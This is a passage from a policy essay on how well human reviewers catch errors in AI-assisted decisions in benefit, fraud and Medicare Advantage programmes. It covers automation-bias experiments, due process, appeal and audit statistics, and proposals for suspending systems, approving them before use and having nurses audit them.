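Laboratory research offers some support for holding people accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to how well they handled test flights. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. An agency shouldn't expect reviewers to feel accountable just because they have to sign a form.

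In Beck's experiment, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, but a small amount of extra work had a clearer one. When participants who flagged an error also had to type in the correct figure, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. An agency that requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override is asking for much more work than typing one number, which takes a few seconds.

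Reviewers need some way to learn how reliable a system is, but there is even less evidence on feedback. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules, and 94 of them also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

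The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They agreed with good and bad chatbots at about the same rate, which didn't change significantly over the 45 questions. Using a tool for longer may therefore not teach people when to trust it. Telling them which errors they missed is an obvious remedy, and airport screeners already get this feedback, but there seem to be few controlled experiments on it with people who review AI advice.

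### Judging the case first

In the sample course, the nurse searches the records before seeing the software's finding. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test of this order. It involved 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's. Of the doctors, 43 gave their own answer first and 27 saw the AI's answer first. Those who answered first scored 82% after seeing the AI's answer, and those who saw it first scored 85%. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%.

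The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who relied on it usually benefited. The result is not a strong reason to show reviewers the software's answer first, because a test with more wrong advice could have favoured the opposite order.

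Answering first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought. When doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An agency that recorded first opinions could make the same comparison and count how often reviewers abandoned a correct decision after seeing the software's answer.

However, the software should not see the reviewer's opinion first, because it may repeat that opinion and the reviewer could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation. In a sample of the cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases.

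Making a judgment before consulting an AI doesn't make people good at noticing when it has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but apparently couldn't tell whether its influence had helped. Every student received the lecture, so the study doesn't show what effect it had.

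### When distrust makes results worse

Gosciak's results show how much accuracy caseworkers could lose if training only made them suspicious of suggestions. On questions for which the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw no suggestion were correct 38% of the time. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%.

Suppose caseworkers answer 100 such questions with help from a chatbot that gets 85 of them right, which is about the accuracy the researchers measured for a real chatbot built for this work. Suppose also that a course on AI errors frightens the caseworkers into ignoring the chatbot completely.

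| | Correct answers where the chatbot is right (85 questions) | Correct answers where it is wrong (15 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 62 | 3 | 65 |
| After the course | 32 | 6 | 38 |

The course makes caseworkers twice as successful when the chatbot is wrong, but they give 27 fewer correct answers overall. Gosciak and colleagues consider it a bigger problem when people don't use correct suggestions than when they accept wrong ones. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. The researchers also caution that warnings might make people trust accurate suggestions less.

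In Beck's experiment, though, people who were already sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. Their doubts may have helped because they could check the company's table for the right figure, whereas a caseworker who doubts a chatbot's account of the SNAP rules may have only a hunch to put in its place. But nobody assigned these attitudes at random, so the result doesn't prove that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

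Many experiments also contain far more errors than real work does, which hides the harm done when reviewers overturn correct outputs. Suppose a course raised the share of wrong outputs that Reviewer B corrected from 40% to 60%, and the share of correct outputs she overturned from 5% to 10%, matching the nurse's rates. If half of 1,000 outputs were wrong, as in the flawed half of the Pakistani trial, the mistakes left after review would fall from 325 to 250. If only one in ten were wrong, which is closer to real work, they would rise from 105 to 130.

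### From experiments to a benefits office

No published study appears to have tested whether training helps reviewers catch AI mistakes inside a US federal benefit or fraud programme. Gosciak's experiment comes closest in subject, but it didn't test training, and its caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide who is eligible. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, found high use at sites where staff took an active part in training, but someone who uses a chatbot often may still accept its mistakes. *Future directions for BPA*, an OECD chapter on behavioural research in public administration, calls for more research to develop practices that help civil servants use AI safely.

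Results from students and pilots could overstate or understate how many mistakes trained caseworkers would catch. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, on the same screen as the aid, while Dana's reviewer has payroll records that contain the original mistake and has to phone somebody to discover it. Better checking habits would help less without reliable information to check. But experienced caseworkers know their programme and may notice an implausible result that a student would miss.

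Understanding the output doesn't guarantee the intended result, either. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in public employment agencies, where caseworkers received predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work. The aim was to shift caseworkers' effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed what they did, but not as intended.

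Rare errors are another obstacle. A doctor who reads six recommendations from software that is wrong 2% of the time has an 89% chance of seeing no errors, whereas half of the doctors in the Pakistan experiment saw three. People may also pay less attention as software improves. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. A reviewer fresh from training might check carefully for a week and then stop after several hundred correct outputs, which a 75-minute experiment would not detect.

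Training can also become outdated when the model changes. The researchers in Pakistan used ChatGPT-4o in their first trial and ChatGPT-5.1 in their second. If practice mainly helps with the kind of failure people have practised on, as Bahner and colleagues found, reviewers who learned an old model's mistakes might check for the wrong ones after an update. OMB no longer explicitly requires agencies to retrain reviewers when a model is updated.

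An agency could test its own course at little extra cost by training half its reviewers a few months before the rest, then giving both groups the same mixture of seeded errors and correct outputs. It would need about 350 seeded errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught. Twelve reviewers in each group, each tested on 30 errors, would provide 360, though the agency would need more reviewers if some were consistently much better than others. Testing the first group again just before the second group's course would show whether the benefit had lasted.

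## What protects people when the first reviewer misses the mistake?

Even a well-trained reviewer will approve some wrongful refusals. People who are refused can appeal, but most don't, so an agency also needs ways to find mistakes that nobody has reported.

### Notice, reasons and a fresh decision

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the person knows what to dispute. Dana can respond with her pay slips if the letter shows the warehouse's figure of $2,200 beside the $1,100 she declared, but if it mentions only "inconsistencies", she has to guess what they are. An adjudicator then has to decide the claim afresh by weighing all the evidence, including anything new, instead of asking whether the first decision looked reasonable. An adjudicator who starts from the score of 82 could easily repeat the reviewer's mistake.

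The constitutional guarantee of due process sets a minimum, and people can enforce it in court, unlike the appeal clauses in OMB's memos. The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had told George Eldridge by letter that his disability appeared to have ended, and they cut off his benefits after reading his written reply. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three things:

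- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a family could lose "the very means by which to live" while it waited. Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, and most decisions relied on medical reports, so the Court thought written procedures were enough. It accepted that a final decision could take more than a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted signs that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture because of the cut, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed.

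Suppose Dana had already been receiving $500 a month when the agency stopped her payments because of the score. Her interest in the payments is strong because eligibility depends on low income, as it did for welfare in *Goldberg*. The risk of error is high because about 85% of the agency's flags are wrong, and a call to the payroll office would remove much of that risk. The government wants to save staff time and avoid paying fraudsters. If it kept paying all 5,850 flagged people for a month while it checked, $450,000 would go to the 900 committing fraud. If it stopped all the payments for that month, it would withhold $2,475,000 from 4,950 honest people.

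On these facts, Dana has a good argument for notice and a chance to respond before the money stops. Her right to speak to someone may depend on what the agency accuses her of. Pay slips can show how much she earned but not whether she meant to deceive anyone, and the Court recognised that written evidence works badly when credibility is in question. An agency therefore has a weaker case for refusing a hearing if it calls a wage discrepancy fraud. But Dana would need evidence of the error rate, which she can't get from an agency that has never measured it.

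### The few who appeal

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

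KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures from the six largest insurers. In 2025 they refused 12% of standard requests, and 67% of appeals succeeded. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so the latest figure for the share of refusals appealed is still from 2024. The apparent fall in the success rate may not be real, because the 2025 figure covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

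The success rate of appeals, like the 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict, is weak evidence about refusals that nobody challenged. Of every 100 refusals in 2024, only 11.5 were appealed and 9.3 were reversed. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unchallenged ones were correct, to about 98%, if none were. Even 9% may be too high, because a doctor can win an appeal by sending a document that was missing from the original request.

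In the Supreme Court case *Eldridge*, critics of the disability programme cited a reversal rate of 58.6% in one group of appeals. Across all denials, 12.2% were reversed, or 3.3% excluding reversals at an early stage, usually within about two months. These figures leave out mistakes that nobody challenged.

Estimating the real error rate requires a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS inspector general, used such a sample. Coding experts, and physicians where necessary, re-examined 247 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. An estimated 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The insurers had corrected only about 3 in every 13 of these refusals within three months, mostly after appeals. In the same year,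 more than eight in ten appeals succeeded. The sample is too old to give today's error rate, but it shows how much the error rate among all refusals can differ from the success rate of appeals.

The appeal figures for nursing home care like Walter's are worrying by themselves. HHS-OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covered requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals, so the insurers reversed about 17 of every 100 refusals. The company behind nH Predict, naviHealth, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. The figures don't show whether software or staff caused the refusals.

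Success rates also vary widely by service and insurer. For inpatient rehabilitation, HHS-OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives an overall rate of 43% and a range of 14% to 86% across insurers.

A high reversal rate on appeal can be a good sign. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans have no such automatic medical review, and they reversed only 47% of appealed refusals in 2025. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage plans look more carefully at the first appeal.

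### Errors that a single file can't show

An appeal helps one person, but Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with federal agencies on data and AI, told OMB that individual appeals can be "exceptionally poor at correcting systemic errors" in benefit programmes. Finding those errors requires somebody to review many cases together.

Random audits catch wrong decisions that nobody disputes. If 13% of an agency's refusals were wrong, a random sample of 400 would usually estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Rare mistakes among approvals are much harder to find. Dana's agency leaves 94,150 claims a month unflagged, and 100 of them are fraudulent. An audit of 400 unflagged claims would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no fraud, and auditors would have to investigate about 9,400 to find ten fraudulent claims. The agency could take a larger sample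 of claims that scored just below the threshold and a smaller one from the rest. CMS already reviews samples of refusals when it audits Medicare Advantage insurers, but HHS-OIG noted in 2022 that CMS didn't calculate how often those refusals were wrong.

Tracking results by group can reveal unequal treatment. Medicare Advantage insurers refused skilled nursing care to nursing home residents 40% of the time and to everyone else 11%. There may be a good reason, since residents already receive some care where they live, but a reviewer looking at one file wouldn't see the gap. HHS-OIG recommended that CMS investigate it, and CMS neither clearly accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

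Green wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities. They would need to track errors too. If reviewers correctly overrode 10% of the software's refusals in each of two groups, the groups would appear to be treated equally. But if 12% of the refusals in one group and 40% in the other were wrong, the reviewers would have left 2 mistakes per 100 refusals in the first group and 30 in the second. Many agencies also lack the data for such comparisons. According to RegLab, 21 of 25 agencies that filed equity plans reported serious data problems.

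A caseload limit prevents mistakes caused by haste, which a hurried reviewer can't fix alone. The agency also has to decide what to do with the flags above the limit. If Dana's agency guaranteed 20 minutes per flag, its ten reviewers could handle 4,200 a month, leaving 1,650 unreviewed. Unless the agency hired more people or raised the threshold, the wait for claimants would grow every month. It could pay them provisionally while they waited, so that they didn't go without money because the agency was understaffed.

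Pay can influence how reviewers decide doubtful cases without any of them noticing. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed amount per patient, which gives them a possible reason to refuse care, and WISeR's companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Paying WISeR's companies a flat fee per review would remove the reward for refusing but would encourage speed. The payer could tie part of the fee to accuracy in random audits, counting both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Medicare Advantage can't remove the incentive without giving up its fixed payments, which is a good reason to audit its insurers more closely.

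The power to suspend a system matters when one fault affects many people, because a reviewer who corrects a single case leaves the others unchanged. In a case from the 2022 report, an insurer's software chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider on a $108 claim, which made the provider appear to be outside the plan's network. The insurer found the fault only after HHS-OIG asked about the claim, and said that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

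An agency should decide in advance when to pause automated recommendations to refuse claims. For example, it could audit 100 random refusals a month and pause the recommendations if 20 or more were wrong. With a true error rate of 10%, this rule would cause a pause about once in 500 months. If the rate rose to 25%, the rule would cause a pause in the first month about nine times out of ten. The agency would then have to reopen the earlier refusals and keep processing new claims while engineers fixed the software.

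### Approval before use

Green proposes doing much of this checking before an agency starts using a system. The agency would first have to rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is. It would then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open testing.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
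|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it has to test them together, ideally with members of the public and then with its own staff. Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work until the evidence shows that it does. The agency would publish its case for using the algorithm and could not use it until the public or a democratically accountable body approved.

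One of his models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For federal agencies, he suggests notice and comment, the usual process for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them. This is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency still makes the final decision.

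The testing needn't take much staff time. A trial in which 30 reviewers each spent two days would take 480 hours. Michigan had to re-examine 62,784 fraud findings, which would take almost 21,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

Delay in rulemaking is a bigger problem. RegLab cites a GAO study in which major rules took about four years on average, and other research in which most rules took one to two years. A vendor might replace its model several times before the agency could use it. To avoid repeating the process for every version, the agency could seek approval for the system's purpose, its maximum error rates and the rule for suspending it, then test each new version against those limits.

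In a public review, residents and council members can judge whether a city should score families for fraud risk, but they would need independent specialists to tell them whether tests of the scoring system were sound. Public review could also help people evade fraud detection, a problem RegLab illustrated with the mock instruction "IRS, please consult with tax cheats". To reduce that risk, an agency could publish its error rates but keep secret its threshold and the clues it looks for.

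### Nurses as auditors

*FairCare Verification* (2026), a memo by Y. Tony Yang for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes stronger checks on Medicaid's private plans. Its two main reforms are Community Algorithmic Impact Statements and Nursing-Led AI Audit Brigades. Yang would also give patients explanations and appeal protections, and use contracts to stop companies from exploiting patient data. The main argument for reviewing many cases together is that civil rights enforcement still depends largely on individual complaints, while an algorithm's harm may be visible only in statistics about many patients.

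Medicaid is a sensible place to begin, because no outside reviewer automatically checks its plans' refusals. Yang's proposal could also start sooner than Green's, because it relies on CMS guidance, civil rights enforcement, certification of health software and state contracts, none of which needs a new law. But states would probably move at different speeds, and civil rights enforcement looks less promising now that HHS no longer treats unequal effects alone as a violation of Title VI.

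The cost of auditing seems modest. If a state has ten plans, and nurses spend an hour on each of 400 refusals per plan every year, the audits would take 4,000 hours a year, the work of between two and three full-time nurses. The cost of impact statements would depend on how many communities took part and how often plans changed their software.

Nurses are well placed to notice when a patient's notes describe more need than the plan's summary does. They would still need specialist doctors to help review some treatments, and statisticians to establish whether a model treats disabled patients worse than others with similar needs. They should work for someone other than the plan they audit.

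### Compared with decisions made without AI

Extra safeguards for AI can leave people worse off by preserving a slower or less accurate process. A former California Supreme Court justice and a former senior official in Social Security's appeals operation were among those who told OMB, in RegLab's letter, that human decisions on eligibility for SNAP food assistance contain errors 44% of the time. The federal measure behind that figure also counts procedural mistakes, such as a faulty notice, so the share of wrong outcomes is probably lower. In the 2019 sample, HHS-OIG estimated that 18% of insurers' payment refusals broke Medicare's rules or the insurers' own, often because someone overlooked a document or programmed a system incorrectly.

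Slow decisions also harm people. Before the pandemic, states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the rate fell below 60% when applications surged. Requiring another review of every claim would have made the queue longer.

RegLab was particularly worried that OMB's draft would create a separate appeal about AI alongside the appeals people already had. This objection is convincing, because one appeal about Dana's wages and another about her score would take longer and might produce conflicting answers. M-25-21 avoids this by letting agencies use an existing process.

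The draft also prohibited agencies from using AI that produced significant disparities they couldn't mitigate. RegLab replied that agencies should compare those disparities with the ones in their current decisions. Suppose staff working alone wrongly refuse 10% of one group and 20% of another, while staff with AI wrongly refuse 6% and 10%. Banning the AI because of the remaining gap would hurt both groups.

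The comparison has to use real measurements, though, because an agency could excuse almost any software by assuming that its staff were worse. The agency could send one claim in 20, chosen at random, to staff who never see the score, then have senior adjudicators check samples from both groups without knowing which group each claim came from. RegLab proposed a similar comparison as a better way to find errors than individual appeals. The agency should also look at how the errors are distributed. Reviewers make different mistakes, so someone wrongly refused by one may succeed with another on a second application, but the same software will probably refuse that person again.

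RegLab also wanted OMB to limit the strict rules to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision, and OMB's final memo used nearly those words. This limit exempted harmless tools, such as software that reads handwritten digits, but its boundary is unclear, which lets agencies exclude more important systems.

### When software can approve alone

Some approvals don't need a human reviewer. If people spent 20 minutes on each of the 52.8 million Medicare Advantage requests decided in 2024, insurers would need about 10,500 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 4.1 million refusals would take about 800. In practice it would take more than 800, because reviewers would also see requests that the software couldn't approve but a person would. Large insurers have pledged to expand real-time approvals by 2027, and patients would benefit from faster answers.

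It is defensible for an agency to automate approvals fully and have a person review every proposed refusal when the criteria are clear, tests show that the software applies them accurately, and a wrong approval does little harm. Due process is less of an obstacle to automating approvals because an approval takes nothing away from the person who receives it. The agency still has to audit a random sample of approvals, or nobody will notice if the software starts approving too many cases.

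The arrangement is much harder to defend for risky surgery, where a wrong approval can injure the patient, or for a large payment to a new supplier that might disappear. It can also harm claimants in benefit programmes. Someone who receives $500 a month by mistake for two years could face a $12,000 debt, so an agency that lets software approve payments should be willing to write off overpayments caused by its own honest mistakes.

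Reviewers in such a system would know that the software had approved none of the files they saw, which might make them more inclined to refuse. The agency could mix in some requests that the software would have approved and hide the software's result on every file. If reviewers refused many of the added requests, senior clinicians could check whether the software was too generous or the reviewers too strict.
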